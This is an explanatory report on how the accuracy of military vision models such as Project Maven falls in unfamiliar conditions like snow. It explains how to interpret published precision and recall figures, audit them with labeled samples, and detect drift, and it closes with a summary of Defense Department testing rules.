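Because the objects and the background changed together, these accounts don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Liu and colleagues could separate such effects for radar only by changing one condition at a time. If the 70% and 30% figures are precision, some of the drop may have come from emptier scenes. For example, a model that finds 80% of people and draws 34 false boxes per hour of video has a precision of about 70% when 100 people pass in an hour. When 18 people pass, it makes about 14 correct detections and the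 same 34 false ones, so its precision is about 30%. That drop could be mistaken for an effect of the jungle, even though the model still finds 80% of people.

If the figures are recall, that explanation fails, because recall doesn't depend on how many people are present. The model would have missed 70 of every 100 people or objects, compared with 30 in Afghanistan, and would need more jungle images in its training data. If the figures are precision, a higher display threshold might be enough.

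### Ukraine from February 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and pass its locations to Ukraine. Manson said on Fresh Air on March 26, 2026, that the vision models, trained on Middle Eastern imagery, now had to find Russian tanks in snow. In The Wire China, she says the models couldn't recognize tanks, couldn't recognize objects in snow, and couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. The last failure made them unusable for battle damage assessment, or judging whether a strike has destroyed its target.

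She reports that "detection scores" in Ukraine had fallen to between 10% and 30%. This may refer to recall, the share of vehicles that the models found, but engineers also use "detection score" for the confidence score on each box. In that case, a model might place its box correctly on a snow-covered tank but score it 0.2, and the display threshold might hide it. Lowering the threshold would bring back some tanks, along with more false boxes. A model that produced no box on the tank at all would need new training images.

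A range as wide as 10% to 30% may cover several algorithms, several kinds of equipment or several weeks, and Manson doesn't say which. It also can't measure the turret problem, because a model could find every tank in an image and still be useless for damage assessment if its labels didn't include wrecks.

Some of the early trouble in Ukraine came from the network rather than the models. Manson told Fresh Air that the platform often took eight seconds to respond, because data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times, and that some data was lost on the way. When a tank didn't appear on the screen, an analyst couldn't easily have known whether the model had missed it or the network had lost the detection. Any accuracy figure compiled from what users saw would have included both kinds of failure.

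Scores began to rise again after the vendors retrained their models. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians. The snow had also melted by then, so the better results in late spring don't show how well the retrained models would have done in February.

### Soldiers at 84%, Maven at about 60%

The most widely repeated Maven figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. Two months later, York (2024) reported in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven is closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Other outlets have repeated the numbers but described what they measure differently, including DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, and Air Force Times, in a March 2026 article by Katie Livingstone.

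| Restatement | What people and Maven identified | Maven in worse conditions | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | A tank | 30% in snow | Bloomberg |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Objects | Lower outside deserts, with no figure | Tests, in a summary of Bloomberg's report |
| Air Force Times | Objects | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Pentagon data in Bloomberg's report |

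All three versions give 84% and 60%, and none names the person who supplied the figures. York applies them only to tanks. The other two apply them to objects in general, although a model that finds 60% of tanks may do much better on ships or much worse on people. Air Force Times also broadens "snow" to bad weather and poor visibility, and reports the figures in the present tense, two years after Bloomberg published them. York's wording is the most specific and the safest to use, as a statement about tanks and snow in or before early 2024.

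"Correctly identify a tank" most naturally refers to one of two tests. In the first, soldiers and software search the same scenes, and the tester measures what share of the tanks each finds, which is recall. In the second, the tester shows them pictures of single vehicles and asks what each one is, which is easier because nobody has to find the vehicle first. A less natural reading is precision, but an official speaking loosely might have meant that 60% of the software's boxes labeled "tank" contained tanks.

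The comparison also depends on soldiers and software having worked from the same images, and none of the three restatements says that they did. York mentions "various types of imaging data". If the soldiers saw more close-up drone video and the software more satellite images, part of the 24-point gap would come from that difference. The soldiers may also have had more time per image than they would in a targeting cell, or known roughly where to look. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had trouble judging its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Someone must have produced one to get the 84% figure, but there is no public account of how.

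York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so the model's fall from 60% to 30% can't show how much of the problem was unfamiliar imagery. Detectors can fail in snow even when trained on it, as in the Swedish drone tests by Mokayed and colleagues. If soldiers' accuracy also fell by half, from 84% to 42%, the model would have coped with snow about as well as they did. If their accuracy stayed near 84%, most of the loss would be specific to the model. The sample of snowy images may also have been small, which would make the 30% imprecise.

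The 60% and 30% figures may not come from the same test. The corps had run exercises with Maven since 2020. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, late that year, the target was an inflatable tank in the open at the corps's base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Ground truth is easy to establish in such an exercise, and the target is easy to recognize. But North Carolina gets little snow, so the snow figure probably came from somewhere else, perhaps Ukraine. If so, the snowy scenes may also have differed from the others in distance, camouflage and type of tank.

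A commander needs to know how well soldiers and software do together, which depends on how they divide the work. The estimates here assume that both figures, 84% for soldiers and 60% for the software, are recall, the share of tanks found. If soldiers and the software both search every image, together they miss only the tanks that both miss. If their misses are unrelated, that is 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of tanks, so they find about 94%. If soldiers only review the software's boxes, they can't find more than the 60% it has marked. If they also wrongly reject 16% of the correct boxes, they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%.

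If soldiers still found 84% of tanks in snow, the first arrangement, in which they keep looking at the raw images, would find about 89%, and the second, in which they don't, about 25%. The first figure would be lower in practice because soldiers and the model both have trouble with some of the same tanks, such as those under trees. The same model, with 60% accuracy, could therefore help a unit that keeps looking at the raw images and harm one that stops.

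### Chinese ships and a drop of water

Maven's maritime work has no public accuracy percentage. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them, partly for use on the cheap drones it might need to defend Taiwan. At a demonstration in the summer of 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw an algorithm recognize a Chinese destroyer.

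Manson has described that result with different degrees of enthusiasm. She told The Wire China that the detection of boats "got so good" that officials eventually showed it to Caine. In the Carnegie podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), she said of the same demonstration that the algorithms could sometimes recognize the destroyer. Both descriptions may be fair, because a few good clips are enough for a demonstration but don't show how often the model succeeds. Her overall assessment was negative in both interviews. She said that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be" and that automatic target recognition on the drones hasn't been successful.

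Some of these algorithms run on video from vessels with a single camera, and a drop of seawater on the lens can interrupt the tracking of a ship. More training images wouldn't help much with a covered lens. Tracking is harder than detection in one respect, because the software has to follow the same ship from frame to frame and small risks add up. If spray has a 2% chance of breaking the track in any given second, the chance of holding it for a full minute is 0.98^60, or about 30%. A second lens that got wet independently would cut the risk to 0.04% per second and raise the chance of holding the track for a minute to about 98%. One wave would often wet both lenses, so the real gain would be smaller, but it is presumably why Manson expects boats with several lenses to cope better.

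Developers adapted Maven algorithms that had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks to work with drones' onboard cameras, and the change of viewpoint may also have reduced accuracy. Other problems were unrelated to accuracy. The algorithms arrived late and were hard to install on drones from different manufacturers. The manufacturers also preferred their own vision software, although Manson understands that it was trained on far less data.

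Planners may accept lower accuracy at sea than on land. Officials argued to Manson that a weapon that misses at sea hits water, and that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. An algorithm that could detect a ship but not identify it might then be good enough, but only if there were no civilian, American or allied ships in the area.

### Claims of later improvement

Officials say Maven has improved a great deal, but they mostly don't give accuracy figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery and oversees part of Maven, has made the largest claims. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reported that the agency's vision models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections by the time Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who oversaw Maven's expansion there, retired in November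 2025. Joe O'Callaghan, the agency's director of AI mission, said "every commander is using the AI".

These are claims about speed, volume and adoption. A billion detections at a precision of 60% include 400 million false ones. A model that works five times faster at the same precision also gives analysts five times as many false boxes per hour. Heavy use is somewhat better evidence, since operators in Somalia abandoned software that didn't help them. But commanders might value the platform for its maps and messaging even if they distrust the detections. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Sergeant Major David Huntington of the Army's V Corps makes a similar claim, that Maven speeds up and improves decisions.

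Individual identifications in Ukraine are more informative. Saul David writes in his Literary Review review of Manson's book that, about a year into the war, upgrades to Maven were helping the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers, artillery-tracking radars and air defense radars. A Ukrainian army officer told Manson that the effect in those months "was huge". She described to Fresh Air a kind of case in which the Ukrainians' own information showed only a truck, but the Americans correctly identified it as a missile launcher. Distinguishing a launcher from a truck is the sort of subclass problem that Microsoft had once given up on.

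The launcher's discovery can't be credited to the vision models alone, because the platform combines more than 160 intelligence feeds, and an intercepted radio signal may have revealed the launcher. Kraus reports that the corps passed along 267 targets on its record day, but that count of nominations doesn't show how many were wrong or how many real targets the system missed. Manson reports that a senior commander who used the platform in 2023 graded it C-plus, but that grade covers everything from the software's speed to its detections.

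None of these claims addresses how the models perform in a new region. Maven's biggest test so far, the 2026 war with Iran, took place largely over the kind of arid ground that its training data has long emphasized. Good detection there would be useful to Central Command, but it would be little evidence of how well the models would work for a unit deploying to Norway or Taiwan.

### An Air Force experiment and Ukrainian drones

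The best-documented military example outside Maven was a test of an experimental program that the Air Force had not fielded. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in December 2021 in remarks that Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had been trained on angled views from one sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

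Unlike most of the Maven figures, Simpson's account comes from a named official and describes a known change in the data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he said only that the program did well under the original conditions, without giving a figure. The 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy worried him more than the low accuracy. An analyst can allow for a program that reports low confidence, but this one's scores would have led the analyst to trust it. Simpson blamed the choice of training data. Defense One pointed out that more data was hard to get because nobody can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side the way a car company photographs pedestrians.

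Air Force Times repeated Simpson's figures in 2026 and described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". The original report describes a test, so the 25% is not a field result.

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the rest are camouflaged. That sounds like recall below 50%, though he gave no date, season or count. Russian crews hide their vehicles on purpose, so this isn't drift in the usual sense, and the rate would presumably rise if they stopped. Matviyuk says autonomous targeting works well in massive offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

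Maven's 60% has little in common with Matviyuk's figure, although Livingstone writes that it supports Matviyuk's claim. A small drone's camera films a vehicle at close range in the last seconds of a flight, while Maven's models search satellite and drone imagery of wide areas for equipment that may not be there.

Ukraine's long-range drones use machine vision differently, to navigate. York cites a CNN source who said that each drone carries satellite and terrain data, which lets it follow its planned route under jamming and hit within meters of its target. "Accuracy" here means how close the drone hits to the intended point. A drone can hit the right coordinates without recognizing anything there, so the claim can't be compared with a detection rate. Snow could still cause errors by covering the landmarks that the drone compares with its stored images. Neither Matviyuk nor CNN's source gave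 a separate figure for winter.

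## How a drop in accuracy can be measured after fielding

A unit in the field has its model's detections but rarely has the ground truth it needs to calculate recall. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for radar. Nobody knows when or where an uncooperative target will appear, and confirming one takes manual checking, a second source or later analysis. For a tank, the second source might be a drone that passes two days later or an intercepted radio call, but for many vehicles there is never a second source.

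The ground truth that arrives after fielding mostly concerns the boxes the model drew, because a missed tank has no box for an analyst to check. A log of confirmed and rejected boxes can therefore give a fair estimate of precision, but not of recall. If analysts confirm six of eight boxes, the precision is 75% whether there were six tanks in the valley or sixty.

Engineers can look for a drop in accuracy after fielding by labeling a sample of new images by hand, comparing the new images with the training images, or monitoring the scores the model gives its detections. Only hand labeling measures accuracy directly, but it is the slowest and most expensive method.

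### The missing human baseline

A drop in recall can come from harder images or from the model, and even an accurate recall figure doesn't show which. To tell, evaluators need a human baseline, the share of the same targets that people find. The published Maven figures don't include a human baseline for snow.

Maven's team had no such baseline. Its members also doubted that the comparison was fair, Manson told The Wire China, because an algorithm can scan far more territory than people could and then pass what it finds to a person to check. That is a reasonable argument for using a mediocre algorithm when nobody would otherwise look. A baseline is still possible, though, since people would only have to search a sample of the same images. Users will make some comparison anyway. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, told the Air Force that users will judge an AI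 system against how well the work went before it arrived.

Good baselines are rare outside the military too. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for comparing people and algorithms on the same task. *Position* (2025), a paper on human baselines for large AI models, still found existing baselines too loosely run and too poorly documented to support claims that a model beats people.

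A test of analysts' accuracy at target recognition would need to hide the model's boxes from them and allow only as much time as they get in a real targeting cell. The ground truth would also have to come from a source other than those analysts' labels, because otherwise they would score 100% by definition.

Labels made by people can also make the model's recall look higher than it is. Suppose a scene holds 100 tanks, the labelers find 84 and the model finds 60. If the model misses every tank that the labelers miss, such as those under trees, its measured recall is 60 out of 84, or 71%, although its true recall is 60%.

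### Auditing a labeled sample

In an audit, people mark every target in a random sample of images the model has recently processed, without seeing the model's boxes. Recall is the share of those targets that the model found. The same labels give precision.

The main difficulty is sample size. If r is the measured recall and n is the number of labeled targets, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

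For a recall of 60% measured on 50 targets, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. The true recall is therefore probably between 46% and 74%. If the model used to find 80% of targets, this audit shows that its recall has fallen. With only ten targets, the margin is about 30 points, so a measured recall of 60% is consistent with no drop.

| Labeled targets | 95% interval if measured recall is 60% | Excludes an earlier 80%? |
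|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | No |
| 25 | 41% to 79% | Barely |
| 50 | 46% to 74% | Yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | Yes |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | Yes |

The formula is rough for very small samples. The Wilson interval is better and gives 31% to 83% for ten targets, which still includes 80%. The table also treats the earlier 80% as exact. If that figure also came from only 50 targets, the estimated drop is 20 points with a margin of about 17.5 points, so the audit only just detects it.

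The n in the formula is the number of targets, not images, and most military images contain no targets. If one image in a hundred shows a tank, people have to search about 5,000 images to find 50 tanks. At a minute per image, that is 83 hours of work.

Labeling only the images in which the model drew a box saves time but leaves out the tanks it missed, so an audit also has to include images without boxes. Suppose a model has processed 10,000 images, each with at most one tank, and drawn boxes in 500 of them. Auditors check 100 of those 500 and find that the box is on a tank in 60, so they estimate 300 detected tanks in all. They also search 500 of the 9,500 images without boxes and find a tank in 10, or 2%, so they estimate 190 missed tanks. The estimated recall is 300 out of 490, or 61%.

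Nearly all the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the ten missed tanks. The true share of images with a missed tank could easily be as low as 0.8% or as high as 3.2%, which would put recall at 80% or 49%, respectively. The estimate is only a little more precise than one from labeling 600 images at random.

A sample also gives less information than its size suggests when the targets stand together. If the 50 tanks come from five images of parked columns, the model may find a whole column or miss it, depending on the light and the background. To correct for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of targets per image and ρ measures how similar the model's results are for targets in the same image. With ten tanks per image and a ρ of 0.5, the 50 tanks give about as much information as nine independent ones, which puts the audit back near the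 top row of the table.

An audit can also be biased, and more labels won't fix that. According to *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025), scoring only the labeled cases generally gives a biased result unless labels are missing completely at random. In military imagery they usually aren't, because auditors can identify a vehicle in a clear image but have to leave one under cloud unlabeled, and the model is probably weaker under cloud too. Analysts' corrections are easy to collect but are biased in the same way, since they mostly concern boxes that the model drew.

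When auditors can't tell whether some objects are targets, one simple safeguard is to report the highest and lowest possible recall. Suppose auditors confirm 40 tanks, of which the model found 24, and also mark ten blurred shapes that might be tanks, none of which the model found. Recall is 60% if none of the shapes is a tank and 48% if all of them are.

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions to get a more precise estimate from a small number of human labels. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of 10,000 images contain a tank, which helps in estimating how many the fielded model missed. A second model flags tanks in 12% of the 10,000. On 200 of the images that people have also labeled, it flags 13% and the people find tanks in 16%, so the auditor adds the 3-point difference to the 12% and estimates 15%. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of error of about 5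 points. If the second model's only errors are missed tanks, the combined estimate has a margin of about 2.5 points.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the technique to recall and to cases where the labeled and unlabeled data come from different conditions. It was tested on simulated data and a wine-quality dataset, so how much labeling it would save on drone video is still unknown.

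### Comparing new images with training images

An engineer can compare images without any labels and on the first day in a new place. The inputs are a reference sample of training images and a recent batch from the field. Raw pixels are too numerous to compare directly, as Ultralytics' *data drift* explains, so monitoring usually relies on summary figures such as brightness. (Ultralytics makes the YOLO detectors that missed so many cars in the Swedish snow.)

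A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The engineer sorts the values into bins and works out what share of the training data (p) and of the new data (q) falls in each bin. The index is the sum over all bins of:

(q − p) × ln(q / p)

Suppose pixels are sorted into two bins, bright and dark. Bright pixels made up 10% of the training images, and after snowfall they make up 60% of the new ones. The bright bin contributes (0.6 − 0.1) × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.896, and the dark bin contributes (0.4 − 0.9) × ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.405. The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the two, about 1.30.

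A common alarm level for the population stability index (PSI) is 0.25. KubeDojo's *Module 5.5*, part of an online engineering course, treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and higher values as a significant one. It traces the scale to credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether current applicants resemble past ones. There is no reason to expect a PSI of 0.25 to correspond to any particular loss of recall on tanks. A few cloudless days over pale sand might raise the share of bright pixels from 10% to 30%, which gives a PSI of 0.27.

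A population stability index (PSI) of 1.30 shows that the images changed, but not that accuracy fell. A model trained on both snow and bare ground might do well on both, even though a change in the mix would set off the drift alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, makes the same point about data comparisons in general.

The index can also stay near zero while accuracy falls sharply. At 0.46 meters per pixel, a tank hull covers roughly 100 pixels, or 0.01% of a million-pixel image. If the enemy replaced every tank with a type absent from the model's training data, the brightness figures would hardly change.

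Engineers can catch subtler changes by comparing features instead of brightness. DataEval, a software library built with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, includes several tests that do this. In DataEval's worked example *Monitor shifts in operational data*, a pretrained network summarizes each photograph as 512 numbers. One test then trains a small classifier to tell the training photographs from the new ones. If the two sets are alike, the classifier can only guess and scores about 0.5. A score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

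The example compares 5,717 training photographs with 5,823 similar ones that stand in for images from the field. Four tests found no drift. When the developers added random noise to the new photographs, all four detected drift, and the classifier scored 0.9997, far above its alarm level of 0.55. The developers then split the new photographs into five batches and added noise only from 40% of the way through. The tests found drift only in the last three batches. A unit could batch its images the same way to estimate when they began to change.

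Still, the first clean batch scored 0.62 on the classifier test and passed only because the developers had set the alarm level for batches at 0.65. A level of 0.55 would have produced a false alarm. The example also doesn't measure any detector's accuracy on the noisy photographs, so it shows that the tests can pick up noise, but not that the noise lowered accuracy.

In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature for Virginia Tech's National Security Institute and found that drift detectors tend to raise too many false alarms. This is partly because developers tune them to react quickly. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year. If it checks 512 features separately at that rate, about 26 will look abnormal on an ordinary day, so engineers have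 to set a stricter limit for each feature.

Very large batches are also a problem, because almost any two sets of images differ slightly, and a test will detect the difference if it has enough images. One of the tests described in DataEval's *Distribution Shift* therefore treats every batch as if it held at most 75 images, which keeps it from flagging trivial differences.

An engineer who has old labeled images can also use the comparison to estimate accuracy. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to the old images that resemble the new ones. The earlier detector's test set was 90% desert and its new front was 90% snow, so each snowy test image gets a weight of 9 and each desert image a weight of 1/9. This again gives a recall of 35%.

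Reweighting test results to match field conditions gives an accurate estimate only if the model does as well on snow images from the field as it did on those in the test set. If the test set had no snow images, there are no snow results to reweight. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy without new labels commonly assume that the inputs have changed but the relationship between images and their correct labels, P(y|x), has not.

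Concept drift can lower a model's accuracy without changing the images it receives. If a unit decides that burned-out tanks no longer count as targets, some of the model's detections become wrong, but comparing images from before and after the decision cannot reveal this. Someone has to tell the monitoring system about the decision. The US Army Research Laboratory wants to know when concept drift affects its object detectors, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* proposes an alert that uses human feedback to detect it.

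### Watching the model's own scores

Every detection comes with a confidence score, so monitoring the scores takes almost no extra work. If the model is well calibrated, the average score estimates its precision. If four boxes have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.8, and about 80% of such boxes should be correct.

To check calibration, an engineer groups labeled detections by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were correct. Suppose a model draws 100 boxes scored 0.9 and 100 scored 0.6. In the region it was trained for, 88 of the first group and 62 of the second are correct, so both gaps are 2 points. After a move to another region, the model gives the same scores, but only 55 and 35 of the boxes are correct, so the gaps grow to 35 and 25 points. Engineers call the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group, the expected calibration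 error. Here it rises from 2 points to 30.

In that example, precision fell from 75% to 45% while the average score stayed at 0.75, so someone watching only the scores would have seen no change. Calibration measured in one place may not hold in another, and checking it again requires new labels.

The best-known military case is the Air Force's 2021 test of an experimental, unfielded missile-recognition program. After the sensor and viewing angle changed, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. General Simpson called it "confidently wrong", as quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

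If the 90% figure is an average, a monitor that relied on average confidence would have estimated accuracy at about 90%, when it was 25%. But Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which could also mean that nine answers in ten had a high score. He didn't say how many images there were or how confident the program was under the original conditions, so it isn't clear whether the scores changed with the new sensor. A comparison of images would very likely have caught the change, since both the sensor and the angle were new.

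Confidence scores help detect a drop in accuracy when a model's answers become less certain. DataEval includes a monitor that checks whether a classifier's answers are more uncertain than they were on reference images. Its advantage over image comparison is that it ignores changes that don't affect the model, such as a shift in lighting that leaves the answers as certain as before. DataEval's developers acknowledge that the monitor misses cases in which the answers are wrong but remain certain.

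A slightly more robust version counts low scores instead of averaging all of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of labeled test images. The engineer finds the score that 20% of its answers on those images fall below, say 0.7. If 35% of its answers in the field fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 35%. This works as long as a score of 0.7 reflects the same chance of a correct answer in the field as it did in testing.

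Recall is harder to estimate from scores. The engineer can add up the scores of both the boxes the software shows and the low-scoring ones it hides. If the shown boxes' scores total 40 and the hidden boxes' scores total 10, a well-calibrated model has probably shown 40 of 50 real targets, a recall of 80%. True recall may be much lower, because neither total includes targets that never got a box.

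A change in the number of detections can also be a sign of lower accuracy. If a model that drew 40 boxes per thousand images suddenly draws five, there may be fewer tanks in the area or the model may be failing to detect them, so it is worth having someone check.

### How large the errors are without labels

Researchers have tried to make estimates from unlabeled data more accurate, and two recent studies measured how far off these estimates are. Zang and colleagues used recordings from a real radar in different sea conditions. They trained detectors on some recordings, ran them on others, and compared the estimated error rate with the true one in 560 cases. Estimates from average confidence were off by an average of 32 percentage points, and estimates from counting low scores by 27. These averages give equal weight to cases with high and low true error, so that the many easy cases don't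 hide the bad ones. Average confidence was least accurate when the detector performed worst, which is when a unit most needs a warning.

The paper's own two methods were off by 3.8 and 2.2 points. Both compare the model's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. If half the training examples were targets and the model now calls only 20% of cases targets, at least 30% of its answers would have to change to restore the old mix, so the estimated error rate is about 30%. When the detector had to sort cases into five classes instead of two, the two methods were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points, while average confidence was off by 38.

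The calculation assumes that the mix of real targets stays about the same, which is a poor assumption in a war. At a port where 1% of the vehicles are tanks, the method would estimate a 49% error rate for a perfect model whose training set was half tanks. Zang and colleagues point out that the method can also underestimate errors. If a model calls 100 tanks trucks and 100 trucks tanks, the overall mix is unchanged and the method misses all 200 mistakes.

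*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies object detectors on camera images, which is closer to Maven's task. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then discards all but the best. The method uses the discarded boxes. If those around a confident detection also had high scores, the detection is probably right. If a low-scoring box is tightly surrounded by boxes with even lower scores, the model is probably repeatedly detecting something that isn't an object.

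These tests measured accuracy as mean average precision, which summarizes precision and recall across all score thresholds in one number from 0 to 100. The method's typical error was 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.3 and 6.0 for average confidence. (The study's text gives 5.03 and 3.60 for the new method, but the results in its tables average to 4.61 and 3.57.) An earlier technique, from *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), disturbs the network slightly and measures how far the boxes move. Its errors in the same tests were 6.9 and 6.2 points.

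An error of 4.6 points is large relative to the detectors' true scores, which ranged only from near 0 to about 40 on images with simulated noise, fog and snow. The method could distinguish a score of 35 from one of 15, but probably not 30 from 26. Its errors also grew as the images got worse. Because the score combines precision and recall, even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether the model had begun to miss tanks or to mark more sheds as tanks.

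*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters each image in several ways and checks whether the detector puts its boxes in the same places. It reports over 90% agreement with F1 and two other accuracy measures on everyday and street photographs. This figure can't be compared with the other results because it is a rate of agreement rather than an error in points. The method also misses errors that the detector repeats, such as marking the same boulder as a target in every version of an image.

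All these methods take most of their evidence from the model being checked. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large outside model and measures how well the fielded model agrees with a blend of the two. This should help where the outside model makes different mistakes, but if neither model was trained on images of turretless tanks, they may agree and both be wrong. Military imagery adds another difficulty because real targets are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that class imbalance often makes a model's overconfidence worse, and their estimation tool is designed to correct for this.

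Even refined methods still need some labels. Zang and colleagues note that unlabeled images and a model's outputs can't in general determine its accuracy without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. For example, two valleys could produce identical images and identical detections even though the tanks in one are decoys. The assumption might be that a detection with a given score is as likely to be correct as before, or that the mix of targets is stable. Either assumption could fail when a unit moves to another continent.

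The quicker methods are therefore best used to decide when to run an audit. A comparison of images can show on the day a unit arrives that the ground looks nothing like the training set, and a change in the scores or the number of boxes may follow within hours. Neither is enough to conclude that recall has fallen to 60%. That requires an audit in which someone finds about 50 real targets in the raw imagery, which could take weeks on a quiet front.

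## What Defense Department testing guidance asks for after fielding

The Defense Department requires AI programs to plan for drift before they field a system. Its main rules don't set a minimum recall, an interval between checks, or the drop in accuracy that triggers a new test, so each program picks its own. Maven's choices, if it has made them, are not public.

### Why one test before release isn't enough

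Military testing was developed for equipment that stays the same after approval. If a truck passes its trials, the result holds until someone changes the truck or it wears out. Drift can make a detector's test result outdated even if nobody has changed the detector.

Testing every condition in advance isn't practical. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), an advisory handbook for government test teams, gives several reasons. A model's outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. A vision model may also have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no plain meaning that a tester could inspect. Testers therefore can't easily generalize from the conditions they tried to the ones they didn't.

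The number of combinations of test conditions grows quickly. If testers care about five terrains, four kinds of weather, four viewing angles, three sensors and ten vehicle types, there are 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 2,400 combinations, and 50 targets in each would mean labeling 120,000 targets. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering the interactions between only a few conditions at a time. Covering every pair takes at least 50 combinations, because ten vehicle types and five terrains already make 50 pairs. But a model that fails only on one type of tank, in snow, from a steep angle might still pass, because a test that covers every pair may not include those three conditions together.

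*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A retrained detector is a new model even if only a few hundred of its training pictures are new, and testers can't assume the old model's test score applies to it.

### Who tests and who monitors

Government test teams carry out developmental testing while a system is still being developed, when engineers can fix faults cheaply. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees that work. In operational testing, real users operate the system in realistic conditions. The military services' operational test agencies run these tests, and a Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards and reviews the plans of programs on its oversight list.

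Under the manual, the program manager plans post-fielding monitoring and the test agencies support it. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in weapon systems, assigns that monitoring to the service or agency that owns the weapon, in coordination with the two Pentagon offices that oversee testing.

| Question | Manual 5000.101 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors? | The program manager plans, and test agencies support | The service or agency that owns the weapon |
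| What do they watch? | Data drift, and measures the program selects | Changes in design or environment that could lead to unintended engagements or outside interference |
| How often? | No interval | No interval |
| What triggers a new test? | Criteria that the program manager writes | A change that leaves too little confidence in the earlier tests |
| What must users get? | No explicit notice of a drop in accuracy | Feedback on system status, and training on the system's limits |

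In these documents, "must" and "will" indicate requirements, while "should" and "may" indicate advice or options. Everything in the table is a requirement, but many of the requirements are to write a plan.

Combatant commanders have a smaller role, although their units would usually be the first to meet a new environment. The directive requires them to use weapons in line with the testing and training behind them, but not to measure whether a model still works. The organization that has to monitor a detector may therefore depend on another organization for recent imagery.

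### The operational testing manual

Douglas Schmidt, then director of operational testing, approved Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as Maven's detectors do. It covers the defense agencies, and therefore the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven. It also covers programs under special access controls, so secret programs aren't exempt from testing, though their results may be kept from the public.

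A program's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. It must identify the measures of effectiveness that will need rechecking during operations because new sensors, data feeds or threats could change them. It must also contain a plan for noticing changes in the design or the environment that might call for more testing. The program manager must write down the criteria that will trigger a new operational test and a report on performance after fielding.

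The test agencies must evaluate changes in effectiveness during operations, including changes caused by "model drift", and "enable timely detection of data drift". They must also support the monitoring of fielded systems. The manual's examples are automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem.

The manual defines precision and recall in the usual way, and accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions on a specific dataset. These definitions would clear up the confusion around Maven's published figures, because an official who followed them would have to name the test set when describing a model as 60% accurate.

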